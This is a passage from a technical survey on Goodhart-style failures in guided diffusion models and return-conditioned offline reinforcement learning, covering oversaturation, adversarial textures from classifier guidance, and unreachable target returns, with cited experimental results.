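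The extremal label seems to fit the rest, because the estimates and the noisy images built from them leave the region the network learned. Of the two forms of extremal Goodhart, change of regime describes only the clipping at the end. A higher value makes a pixel brighter only up to the limit, so detail in bright areas disappears, and more training data would not remove that threshold. But saturation starts to rise before any value reaches the limit, and it also occurs in latent models, where the sampler has no such limit.

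What happens before clipping is better described as model insufficiency. Noise can in principle move an image to any point, so the true score exists everywhere, however improbable the point. In the example of the two intervals, the true score would bring the sample back, and only the learned approximation fails. Training on more data from the outlying region would in principle fix the approximation.

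A Goodhart effect also requires the proxy to rise at the goal's expense, and the evidence suggests that oversaturation does not raise the proxy. If it improved the match to the condition, removing it should worsen the match, but the match barely changed. Sadat and colleagues found a class accuracy of 0.97 with CFG and 0.96 with APG, and CLIP scores of 0.31 with both. Zhang's correction lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. By the test set out at the start, an artifact is sampler error if an exact sampler would not show it and it does not raise the proxy.

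Two gaps keep this verdict provisional. An accuracy of 97 per cent leaves little room to show a further rise in log-probability. And neither CLIP nor an outside classifier is the proxy that CFG raises, which is its own implicit classifier. The parallel part belongs to that classifier's gradient, so by its measure extra contrast does improve the match. If saturated images also rate higher on it once they are finished, the label should be extremal after all. (Outside ratings are not neutral either, since *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that most of them rise with the guidance weight.)

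Present evidence suggests that most of the excess saturation is sampler error. Extremal Goodhart through model insufficiency explains at most the remainder, which appears to be small. When Sadat and colleagues raised the guidance weight, saturation kept climbing under CFG but stayed roughly constant under APG, although both used the same network and condition.

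## Textures that satisfy only the classifier

Classifier guidance can raise the classifier's probability for the intended class even when the picture shows little or nothing of that class. The extra probability then comes from faint pixel patterns that mean nothing to a human viewer. Researchers had studied such patterns as adversarial examples for years before diffusion models became popular.

### Adversarial examples and the search for them

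Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, define three kinds of adversarial example for an image classifier f. A constrained example is a natural image x plus a change δ that satisfies

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ the label that a perfect human judge would give

where ε is small enough to make the change nearly invisible. An unconstrained example is any image that f labels wrongly. A natural example is an unaltered photograph that f labels wrongly, such as a shark lying on sand, which a classifier may miss if it relies on the ocean as a cue.

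Tiny changes to an image can have large effects because it contains so many pixel values. A colour image of 128×128 pixels has 49,152. Suppose the log-probability of some class changes by 0.01 per unit change in each value, rising with some values and falling with others. If these slopes stay constant, shifting every value by 0.01 in its favourable direction, which is half a per cent of the range from −1 to 1, raises the log-probability by 4.9. That is enough to raise a probability of 0.5 per cent to 68 per cent. Shifting each value by 0.01 in a random direction would change the log-probability by only about 0.02, because most of the effects would cancel.

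Projected gradient descent is the usual way to find constrained adversarial examples. It computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels, takes a small step along it, shrinks the total change if it exceeds ε, and repeats. Classifier guidance computes the same kind of gradient and adds it at every denoising step. It has no limit ε, but denoising has a similar effect because it pulls the sample back towards natural images.

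Collins and colleagues hypothesize that this combination can itself produce adversarial examples when the classifier is an ordinary one. Images that such a classifier mislabels often lie extremely close to natural ones. A sample that is turning into a dog, for example, can therefore reach a region that the classifier labels "goldfinch" long before it looks anything like a goldfinch, and the denoiser is unlikely to remove so small a change. The result is a coherent picture of a dog that the classifier labels "goldfinch". This hypothesis fits what other groups have seen with ordinary classifiers.

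### The early dispute

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* reported that its classifier gradients could be made ten times as strong without producing adversarial examples. The main evidence is the comparison described earlier, in which raising w from 1 to 10 on an unconditional model increased the classifier's probability and also made the pictures look like the class. Precision rose from 0.56 to 0.76, while recall fell from 0.65 to 0.44. The mismatch between the probability and the pictures was worst at the lowest weight. If guidance had mostly been adding meaningless textures, the pictures should have looked less like the class as the probability approached 100 per cent.

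Ho and Salimans were concerned that classifier guidance might improve FID and the Inception Score without improving the pictures. Both ratings also depend on a classifier, and a pattern that raises one network's probability can raise another's. To test this, they used CFG, which guides the sampler without gradients from an image classifier, and found the same trade-off between the two ratings. On ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, CFG reached an FID of 2.43 at w = 1.3, compared with 2.97 for classifier guidance.

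The test shows that gains of this size don't require gradients from an image classifier, so a good rating alone is not a sign of an attack on a classifier. It doesn't show that classifier guidance made its gains in the same way, since two methods can reach similar ratings in different ways. The ratings also remain in doubt because both come from Inception, and a weakness in that network could favour both methods.

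CFG's implicit classifier can also have errors, and CFG can push samples towards them. An experiment without an external classifier cannot rule this out. Ho and Salimans argue that CFG's steps cannot be an attack on a classifier because they need not follow any classifier's gradient, but the steps can differ from such a gradient only because the learned scores are imperfect.

### Why an accurate classifier can guide badly

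Training penalizes errors in a classifier's probabilities, but guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, which can be wrong even when the probabilities are nearly right. Suppose a classifier's log-probability for the intended class equals the true value plus an error of 0.01·sin(1000x). The probabilities are then correct to within about 1 per cent, so the error would not show up in the accuracy and would barely change the training loss. But the derivative of the error is 10·cos(1000x), which can be as large as 10. If the true gradient is 1, the learned gradient points the wrong way at about 47 per cent of all points, often with several times the correct strength.

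In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) prove that ordinary classifier training does not guarantee accurate guidance, even when the classifier predicts label probabilities well. They measure the classifier's error by the KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities, and the guidance error by the mean squared difference between the true and predicted gradients. If the true label probability is differentiable and some images of the class have an uncertain label, there is a sequence of classifiers whose error shrinks to zero while the guidance error stays above a positive constant. There is also a sequence in which the classifier's error shrinks to zero while the guidance error grows without limit.

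The construction multiplies the true probability by 1 + δ·sin(nx), which adds a ripple with frequency n and size δ. The slope of the ripple in the log-probability is about δn·cos(nx), so its mean square is about (δn)²/2. This stays constant if δ = 1/n and grows in proportion to n if δ = 1/√n. Sahu and colleagues checked both cases on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, with a ripple over most of the plane:

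| Size of ripple | n | Classifier error (KL) | Guidance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 10 | 0.002 | 0.34 |
| 1/n | 1,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.34 |
| 1/√n | 10 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 1/√n | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 330 |

In the last two rows, the classifier became 100 times better while its gradient became about 80 times worse.

A second theorem shows that this can't happen if the data is bounded and the classifier's gradient and curvature obey the same limits as those of the true label probabilities. Under these conditions, a classifier error of ε² limits the guidance error to roughly d·ε/σ², where d is the number of dimensions and σ the noise level. The dependence on ε cannot be improved, so reducing the classifier's error by a factor of 100 guarantees only a tenfold reduction in the guidance error. The guarantee is also weakest when little noise remains.

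These results show that accurate classifiers with bad gradients exist, but not that training produces them. They also cover only w = 1 and average the error over noised images of the class, whereas strong guidance can move samples into regions where such images are rare.

Bad gradients don't necessarily produce bad samples, either. With the ripple of size 0.01, an exact tilt at w = 10 would change the density of any image by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 10 per cent, which is too little to notice. An actual sampler could do worse. With large steps, it would be pushed around almost at random, and a deterministic sampler with very small steps could stall where the ripple's gradient cancels the rest of the update. But neither could gain more than 0.02 in log-probability from the ripple. A small ripple can therefore make guidance unreliable, but it can't create a texture that strongly raises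 the classifier's output. Such a texture requires the classifier's values, not just its gradients, to be badly wrong somewhere.

### The effect of training on noisy images

The classifier in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* was trained on images containing the same noise as the half-finished images it had to guide, which helps explain the absence of adversarial examples. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* that averaging over noise smooths even a very irregular loss function. If the loss lies between 0 and C, its average over Gaussian noise of size σ has a slope of at most about 0.8C/σ. Averaging over noise of size 0.01 shrinks the amplitude of the ripple sin(1000x) by a factor of e⁵⁰, which effectively removes it. With noise of size 0.001, 61 per cent of the amplitude remains.

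Training on noisy images therefore gives the network a smooth target during most of sampling, but protects it least in the final steps. This training doesn't force the network to be smooth, so the theorem of Sahu and colleagues still applies at each noise level.

Many people would prefer to use an existing classifier trained on clean images. Since such a classifier is unreliable on noisy inputs, the usual method gives it the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image. That estimate is an average over many possible images, and the classifier's output for an average image differs from the average of its outputs for the individual images. The method therefore has an error that a better classifier wouldn't remove, as does the one-sample estimate that Dandapanthula and Boffi analysed.

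Shen and colleagues used this method to guide an ImageNet diffusion model with a ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean photographs. In one example, the target was a species of small blue bird. The guidance failed to produce the bird, but the classifier's loss, which was the proxy, still fell to a low level.

They also started from random backgrounds and took 1,000 gradient steps without a diffusion model. Following the gradients of a noise-trained classifier produced recognizable cockerels and goldfinches, while following those of the ordinary ResNet-50 produced patterns that resembled neither. To fix this, they average the gradient over several randomly transformed copies of the estimated image. A meaningless texture usually depends on the exact position of each pixel, so its contributions to the gradient tend to cancel across the copies, while those of a beak or a wing mostly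 remain.

### Experiments with ordinary and noise-trained classifiers

*GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) compared a noise-trained classifier with an ordinary one on synthetic images, each showing one of four sports balls on a white background. Both classifiers had the same architecture and were more than 99 per cent accurate on clean images. On noised images, the noise-trained classifier was right 64 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 27 per cent, barely better than guessing. Guidance used the same step size throughout and rescaled each gradient to a standard length. Each condition produced 64 images.

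The experiment also included two changes to the gradients. The first was to compute them from the estimated clean image. The second was to process them with Adam, a standard optimization method that averages gradients over successive steps and rescales them.

| Classifier | Change to the gradients | Images given the target label | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained | None | 97% | 26.6 |
| Noise-trained | Both | 78% | 34.5 |
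| Ordinary | None | 16% | 126.5 |
| Ordinary | Clean estimate | 39% | 103.3 |
| Ordinary | Adam | 16% | 127.5 |
| Ordinary | Both | 86% | 24.3 |

The guiding classifier itself assigned the labels in this table. With unmodified guidance, the ordinary classifier gave the target label to only 10 of the 64 images, so the guidance did not raise even its own proxy. The classifier's gradients at successive steps were almost perpendicular, as random directions in a high-dimensional space would be. The missing blue bird was a different failure, because the classifier's loss was low and only the picture was wrong.

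The 86 per cent in the last row is weak evidence on its own, because the same classifier guided the images and scored them, and it can't distinguish a real ball from a texture. The drop in FID to about the level of the noise-trained classifier is stronger evidence, although 64 images are very few for estimating FID. Adam had almost no effect without the clean estimate, since averaging gradients helps only when they are already informative.

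*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, a 2025 follow-up by Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, examined classifiers trained to recognize women in celebrity portraits. The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first 100 of 400 noising steps. Using the clean estimate restored most of the accuracy, but the gradients still changed more from step to step than those of a noise-trained classifier.

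Adam made them less stable at high noise levels. A plain moving average that kept 99 per cent of its previous value at each step worked better, and it matched the stability of the noise-trained classifier for the first half of the noising process. The average also weakens guidance early in sampling, because it takes 69 steps to reach half strength with a constant gradient. Vaeth and colleagues intended this because they considered the earliest gradients unreliable.

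In *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024) got good results from ordinary classifiers by improving their calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. They guided an ImageNet model with a ResNet and generated 10,000 images for each version. Using the clean estimate reduced FID from 8.61 to 7.17. Also replacing the ResNet's sharp-cornered activation function with a smooth one reduced it to 6.61, and all the changes together reduced it to 5.19.

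A classifier's log-probability is its raw output for the intended class minus a term that combines the outputs for all classes. Guidance can raise it by adding evidence for the intended class or by removing evidence for the others, and Ma and colleagues show that the combined gradient may point towards regions with few real images. Halving a coefficient in the second term improved FID from 6.20 to 5.27. With this change, the classifier's gradient continued to outline the dog in the guided images until the end of sampling, when it would normally have faded.

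### Adversarially trained classifiers

*GradCheck* calls a classifier robust if it was trained on noised images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) uses the word for adversarial training, which is stronger. Its classifier was also trained on noised images, but before each training step, projected gradient descent altered the images to make the classifier mislabel them. The descent took up to seven steps, limited the change to a length of 0.5, and stopped as soon as the label was wrong.

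Kawar and colleagues cite Srinivas and Fleuret's proof that one can change an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adversarial training uses the gradients to alter the training images, so bad gradients do affect the loss. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still trains its guiding classifier adversarially and gives the same reason.

The comparison used Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional ImageNet model at 128×128 pixels, with their noise-trained classifier as the baseline and 50,000 images per method.

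| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Because the ratings come from neural networks, Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare 200 pairs of images, each pair generated with the same class and starting noise. On average, 25 people judged each pair. In 61.5 per cent of the pairs, most of those who chose a side preferred the adversarially trained classifier's image, and in 31.5 per cent they preferred the baseline's. Across all 5,018 answers, people favoured the adversarially trained classifier 40.4 per cent of the time and the baseline 32.4 per cent, and otherwise saw no difference.

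The human judgements are the best evidence here that adversarial training improves the pictures and not just the ratings. The improvement is modest, however, and could also come from stronger guidance, because Kawar and colleagues ran each classifier at its best strength, w = 2 for theirs and w = 1.5 for the baseline. Stronger guidance would raise precision and lower recall even without adversarial training. These weights are also too low to test strong guidance, where the textures should be most common. Still, the small gap between the two classifiers suggests that training on noisy images had already removed most of the problem at ordinary weights.

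### How much the classifier decides

Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, isolated the classifier's influence by changing only the classifier and keeping the diffusion model and starting noise fixed. Their one-dimensional data formed two narrow classes centred at −1 and 1. With a nonlinear classifier, samples moved to the correct class at a guidance weight of w = 1. With a linear one, many samples meant for one class ended up in the other. Higher weights pushed samples farther from the decision boundary, where the classifier rates both classes equally likely. CFG had the same effect.

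This gives a simple account of why strong guidance improves images. Near the classifier's boundary, the classes mix and the model's samples are ambiguous, and a high guidance weight moves samples out of that area. But if the classifier puts the boundary in the wrong place, guidance moves samples away from the wrong place. Zhao and Schwing conclude that a completely misleading classifier can make samples arbitrarily bad. To correct samples without relying on the classifier, they propose training a second model that moves each generated sample towards its nearest real neighbours.

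They also trace the problem to an assumption in the original derivation of classifier guidance, that the noising process is the same with and without the label. That diagnosis is doubtful, because the assumption holds when the noise is independent of the label, as it is by design. The differences they measured more likely come from the learned networks and the approximations in each step. The experiment with two classifiers doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

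### Classifying the textures

An exact sampler would almost never produce these textures at ordinary weights, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose that one image in 1,000 from an unconditional model really shows the class, and that the classifier gives such images a probability of 0.9. Suppose also that one image in 10²⁰ shows something else but happens to carry a texture that raises the probability to 1. At w = 10, the exact tilt makes the textured images only 2.9 times as common relative to the real ones as they were before. They would not become equally common until w reached about 370. (A reward without an upper limit offers no such protection.)

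A guided sampler still produces these textures because it follows the local slope. It starts from an unfinished image that may be turning into something else, and adding a texture can be the shortest way to raise the classifier's probability. The failed blue bird is still a Goodhart effect, because the proxy rose at the goal's expense. With the unmodified ordinary classifier in *GradCheck*, however, the probability for the target class stayed low, so that failure is an error in the gradient rather than a Goodhart effect.

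Where the proxy does rise, the failure is mainly extremal. The classifier is accurate on images like those it was trained on, but it errs here because the texture moves the image into a region where such images are rare. This is model insufficiency, so training on data from that region should correct the error, and adversarial training supplies such data. The causal label also fits, because the sampler adds the texture directly, whereas unguided samples with equally high probabilities would mostly be real members of the class.

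A smaller part is regressional, because classifiers also make errors on ordinary photographs, well inside the support. Suppose two pictures show the class equally well, but by an accident of training the classifier gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.9. At w = 5, an exact tilt favours the first by a further factor of 1.1⁴, or about 1.5. The favoured picture looks normal and is only less typical of its class than its probability implies. None of the experiments above measured how large this part is. One could estimate it by asking people how many of the unguided samples with the highest probabilities show the class.

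Many researchers would call all of this adversarial. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the term for a related problem, in which a model is pushed towards a high reward during training rather than sampling. In its example, the rating from the reward model used in training rose while other ratings and the visual quality fell. Using a flattened reward, which changes less under small changes to the image and to the reward model's weights, improved all of them. On this reading, the optimizer is the adversary because it searches for the proxy's weak points by the same calculation an attacker would use, and defences designed against attackers reduce the damage.

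The analogy is useful for choosing a defence, but adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent, and there isn't one here. A fixed classifier has no goal, and the sampler does not change its method when someone improves the classifier. People who deliberately steer a generator to fool a classifier are a true adversarial case, because they have a goal and can adapt to each new defence.

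## Target returns beyond the training data

Unlike a class label, which comes from a fixed list, a target return can be any number, including one that no recorded trajectory reached. In offline reinforcement learning, exceeding the recorded returns is often the goal, because the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, which are often mediocre. In 2021 and 2022, several groups tested whether an agent would do better than its recordings if they asked for a higher return.

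### The target return and the guidance weight

A planner that takes a return as its condition can have two settings, the target return y and the guidance weight w.

A small calculation separates their effects. Suppose the returns in the data follow a standard normal distribution, and the model treats the condition y as the true return plus a normal error of variance 1. Under the exact tilt, the returns of the sampled plans have mean wy/(w + 1) and variance 1/(w + 1). The means are:

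| Target | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| y = 10 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

An extreme target return can take a planner outside its training data even at w = 1, where no guidance is added. Raising the target y moves the average return without limit and leaves the variance unchanged, whereas raising the weight w from 1 to 9 moves the average towards the target but never past it, and reduces the variance from 0.5 to 0.1. With y = 2 and w = 9, about one recorded trajectory in 28 does at least as well as the average plan, compared with one in 3.5 million with y = 10 and w = 1.

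Practical samplers can exceed the upper limit. In the earlier brightness example, which has the same form with a target of 2, CFG with DDIM reached an average of 2.33 at w = 5.

Well-known planners differ in which settings a user can change. Decision Transformer has a target return but no guidance weight, so w is always 1. Diffuser (Janner and colleagues) has no target, only a reward strength λ, and increasing λ in the linear baseline raises the average return without limit. Decision Diffuser, which Ajay and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses classifier-free guidance with the return as the condition, so a user can raise both the target and the guidance weight. Lee and Choi (2025) also describe Decision Diffuser in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*.

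### Decision Transformer and RvS

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) trained a language-model architecture on trajectories instead of text. Each time step adds three items to the sequence: the return-to-go (the sum of the remaining rewards), the state and the action. In training, the returns-to-go come from the recorded trajectories, and the network learns to predict the action. At test time, the user supplies the first return-to-go, and the system subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target is 100 and the first action earns 3, the next return-to-go is 97.

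In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) reduced the method to a two-layer feedforward network that takes as input the current state and the average reward required per remaining step. The network matched transformers on many tasks, although its size and regularization needed careful tuning. They suggest that it has to be large because it must represent the policies for low returns as well as the best one.

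When the target is out of reach, dividing by the remaining steps moves an input that starts outside the training data farther outside it as the episode continues. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, the target averages 10 per step, and the agent earns only 4 per step. The required average rises from 10 to 16 after 500 steps and to 64 after 900.

Later versions of Decision Transformer use other conditions, such as future states, example trajectories and learned descriptions of the task, as *DT-JEPA* (2026) recounts.

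### Early tests of high targets

Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range on Atari games and simulated robots. Achieved returns correlated strongly with the targets on every task, and matched them almost perfectly on the game Pong and on two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On the game Seaquest, when the target was higher than the return of the best episode in the training data, the agent's return was too.

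Decision Transformer's Seaquest result is less impressive when compared with plain imitation. The target in the main experiments was 1,450 points, about five times the best return in the data, which implies a best return of roughly 290. Decision Transformer averaged 1,129 points, but the same network trained without any return input averaged 969, over three times the implied best. On Qbert, where the target was also about five times the best return, the network without a return input scored slightly higher than Decision Transformer, at 2,464 points to 2,216. If the paper reports targets and game scores in the same units, most of the improvement over the best return in the data came from something other than the target.

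For HalfCheetah, Chen and colleagues set the target at half of expert performance because it worked better, which they attribute to the relatively low returns in the data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) reports that RvS also required tuning the target for each dataset. Such tuning requires trial runs, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

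Nguyen and colleagues therefore set every target to the expert return. They used three kinds of data from a standard benchmark. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as an expert, "medium-replay" data come from an agent's training up to that level, and "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert data equally. Returns are normalized so that random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

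| Robot and data | RvS | RvS with both remedies | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 83.4 | 91.1 | 87.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 |

The three HalfCheetah rows are close to a controlled experiment, because they share the same robot, method and target and differ only in the training data. RvS reached 83.4 when the data included expert trajectories, but did no better than random actions when it had only the practice history. Whether the target caused a failure therefore depended on whether the data contained examples of it.

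Decision Transformer did not collapse on HalfCheetah. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its attention layers can ignore an unfamiliar return because the return is a separate item in the sequence, whereas a feedforward network has to process the state and return together. To test this, they joined the state and return into one item. The modified transformer followed the target closely and failed quickly once the target exceeded the returns in the training data. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because joining the items also changes the network in other ways. The Walker and Hopper rows show that the transformer isn't always the safer choice.

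A comparison by Chen and colleagues helps to show what Decision Transformer does with a high target. On HalfCheetah's medium data, it reached 42.6, while plain imitation reached 43.1. Since one policy produced all of these recordings, the return input had little to select. On the medium-replay data, Decision Transformer reached 36.6. Imitating everything gave only 4.3, and imitating the best tenth gave 40.8. The return input clearly mattered there, but it took the agent only to about the level of the best recordings. (On Hopper's medium-replay data the agent did somewhat better than an imitator of the best tenth, with 82.7 against 70.6.)

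### Remedies that make performance level off

One of the remedies from Nguyen and colleagues trains RvS so that its performance levels off when the target return exceeds any in the data. It takes the trajectories with the top 5 per cent of returns and raises their return labels by random amounts, so that each label is at least the highest return in the data. Training the network to output the original actions for these inflated labels teaches it to imitate the best behaviour in the data when the target is too high.

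The other remedy gives high-return trajectories more weight in training. On HalfCheetah's medium data, reweighting alone reduced the return from 16.2 to 4.0, while the inflated labels alone raised it to 40.7. The main problem was therefore the network's response to unfamiliar targets, which reweighting didn't fix.

Replacing excessive targets with the highest recorded return would be simpler, but the best replacement varied by dataset. RvS did best with a target of 0.8 times the highest recorded return on Walker's medium data, and with the highest recorded return on the other two Walker datasets. A hard cap also rules out any improvement on the data, while the inflated labels do not.

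Chen and colleagues used another approach in a small test of finding short paths through a network of 20 nodes. The model first predicted the probability of each return. They multiplied this probability by the tenth power of a preference for shorter paths, then drew the target from the resulting tilted distribution. With a ten-step limit, the preference is 9 for a two-step path and 8 for a three-step path, so the tenth power multiplies the odds of the shorter path relative to the longer one by about 3.2. A return that the model gives zero probability stays at zero, so this method can only select targets that the model predicts are possible. Although the training data were random walks, the generated paths were nearly as short as possible, and 15.8 per cent of them combined pieces of different recorded walks.

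### Why the data do not determine an answer

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the ideal return-conditioned policy as

π(a | s, y) = β(a | s) · P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

where β is the policy that produced the recordings, P(y | s) is the probability that β collects the return y from state s, and P(y | s, a) is the same probability when its next action is a. If y never occurs after s, both probabilities are zero and the formula gives 0/0. The data then don't determine any action. The network still outputs one, but its architecture and training decide which, so two networks that agree throughout the data can behave very differently beyond it.

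Rare targets are difficult even when they are possible. Let α be the smallest probability, over all states, that the recorded policy goes on to collect the return requested there. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the trained policy falls short of the ideal one by at most

(C/α) · H² · √(2L)

where H is the length of an episode, L is the prediction error, and C limits how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the recordings do. Halving α doubles the possible shortfall, and α = 0 leaves no guarantee. To guarantee that the ideal policy is itself nearly optimal, they also need an environment with almost no randomness, because a high return may otherwise have been luck.

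They also construct a case without randomness in which this dependence is severe. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, a good step earns 1, but the recorded policy takes it only a tenth of the time. On the worse branch, a good step earns ½, and the recorded policy takes it half the time. A return of 3 requires three good steps on the better branch, with probability proportional to 0.1³ = 0.001, or six on the worse branch, with probability proportional to 0.5⁶ = 0.016. Asking for a return of 3 therefore makes the worse branch about 16 times as likely as the better one.

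Raising the target return within the range of the worse branch increases this preference. Only a target above H/2 rules that branch out, and at most one episode in 10^(H/2) reaches such a return. For a 20-step episode, that is at most one in ten billion. Methods that estimate the value of each step separately avoid this problem because their training data needs to contain only the individual good steps, not a whole episode of them.

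### Higher targets in reward-directed diffusion

The same trade-off occurs in diffusion models that generate images for a requested reward. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023) studies training sets in which only a few examples have reward labels. It shows theoretically that the strength of the target trades off against distribution shift, the gap between the training data and samples that would meet the target.

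A simplified model shows how the trade-off can produce a peak. Suppose rewards in the data follow a standard normal distribution, and a target of a moves their mean to a without changing the variance. The KL divergence from the data is then a²/2, or 2 nats for a target of 2 and 50 nats for a target of 10. If the network's errors cost c units of reward per nat, the achieved reward is

a − c·a²/2

which is highest at a = 1/c. With c = 0.25, a target of 4 achieves a reward of 2, and a target of 8 achieves nothing. The curve has the same form as the one that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling. The constant cost per nat is an assumption, however, and real errors could grow faster or slower.

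*Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) derives an upper bound on how far the achieved reward falls short of the target under classifier-free guidance. The bound depends on a coefficient for the distribution shift at the chosen target. It allows the achieved reward to fall at high targets but does not prove that it will.

*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* also includes an image experiment that changes the target alone. With the guidance level fixed at 100, raising the target from 2 to 10 made pictures of a cat and an astronaut more colourful and vivid but reduced their quality. The paper writes the guidance level as 1/σ², which corresponds to a normal error around the target. Under that assumption, the push on an image x is

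((y − r(x)) / σ²) · ∇r(x)

so it grows with the distance between the target and the current reward. For an image with a reward of 1, a target of 2 gives the reward gradient a factor of 100, and a target of 10 gives it a factor of 900. The push stops when the image meets the target, but it never stops if the target is unreachable. A target set too high therefore acts like a greater reward strength, and the degraded pictures could be due to that as much as to a lack of similar training images.

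### Raising the weight while the target stays in the data

A more recent paper, *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025), shows the effect of the weight separately. It applies classifier-free guidance to a policy that generates one action at a time. In the main experiments, the condition is a goal state. The training goals are states that occur later in the same recorded trajectory, so the model learns from goals that the recorded trajectories reached. With a weight of 0, the policy only imitates the recordings.

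An action's advantage is how much more return it brings than the policy's average in that state. Multiplying a policy's action probabilities by any bounded, non-negative and non-decreasing function of the advantage provably never lowers the policy's expected return. This result covers every positive guidance weight, but it assumes exact sampling and true advantages. It compares each weighted policy only with the original one, so it doesn't guarantee that a higher weight is better than a lower one.

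Performance generally rose with the weight w but sometimes fell at the highest values, probably because the policy had moved too far from the data. Raising w from 1 to 3 increased the success rate from 4 to 30 per cent in a giant maze, and from 13 to 37 per cent in a task where a robot arm guided by camera images moves a cube. But the rate fell from 46 to 41 per cent in a maze with teleporters, and from 10 to 7 per cent with two cubes, although both drops are within the variation between runs.

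In another set of experiments, the condition is a binary label that is 1 when the advantage is at least zero. The exact tilted distribution is then the same at every positive weight, as in the earlier example of two separate intervals. Frans and colleagues nevertheless found that changing the weight could improve performance, so a sampler's departure from its target can help performance as well as hurt it. The improvement may occur because CFG pushes samples away from the other class, which helps if the actions farthest from the bad ones are also the best.

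### Plans that cannot be carried out

A diffusion planner generates states as well as actions, so its plans can include movements that the environment does not allow. In a maze, recorded routes may pass a wall on either side, and the average of a left-hand and a right-hand route goes through the wall. Early in sampling, while both routes are still possible, the denoiser's estimate is such an average. Guidance at that stage can move the plan farther from anything in the data.

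Lee and Choi attribute such failures mainly to inaccurate guidance. The network that guides Diffuser is trained to predict the average return of the finished plans that a noisy plan could become, so it has the same bias as the one-sample estimate that Dandapanthula and Boffi analysed.

Lee and Choi also claim to prove that for any return that isn't constant, there is a noisy plan where this guide's gradient differs from the exact one by at least an amount proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. That can't be true in general, because the two gradients are equal for a linear return on normally distributed data in any number of dimensions. The bias does exist for curved returns, but the proof doesn't establish how it grows with plan length.

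The proposed remedy, LoMAP, projects each half-finished plan back towards the data. At every step, it finds the recorded trajectories most similar to the current denoised plan and adds noise to them to match the noise level of the half-finished plan. It then keeps only the part of the plan that lies along the main directions in which these noisy trajectories vary.

In one test, Lee and Choi gave planners pairs of start and goal positions in a large maze and counted the pairs for which at least one plan crossed a wall.

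| Plans per pair | Diffuser | Diffuser with LoMAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 20 | 62% | 35% |
| 30 | 66% | 38% |

If every plan had the same independent chance of crossing a wall, a rate of 50 per cent with 10 plans would imply 75 per cent with 20 and 88 per cent with 30. The actual rates are much lower, so the failures must be concentrated in certain pairs. The test also used no reward, so it shows that a diffusion planner can produce impossible routes without strong reward guidance, but it doesn't measure how much guidance adds to the problem.

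For walking and running robots, where the planner did pursue return, Lee and Choi compared each planned next state with the one the simulator produced. LoMAP reduced the mean squared error on all nine datasets, for example from 0.83 to 0.51 on Walker's medium-replay data. The effect on returns was less consistent. On Hopper's medium data, the error fell from 0.024 to 0.021 and the normalized return rose from 74.3 to 93.7. On Walker's medium data, the error fell by a quarter but the return rose only from 79.6 to 79.9. Diffuser replans after every action, which may explain why errors later in a plan often do little harm.

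In mazes with a four-legged robot, a two-level planner sometimes proposed intermediate goals on the far side of a wall. Adding LoMAP raised the planner's average normalized return from 55 to 87. In another maze test, guidance towards unusual routes found more alternative routes but also produced more impossible ones, many of which LoMAP corrected. None of these experiments varied the guidance weight, so they provide only indirect evidence of a link between strong guidance and impossible plans. Lee and Choi acknowledge that staying near the data, as LoMAP does, may prevent the planner from finding new behaviour.

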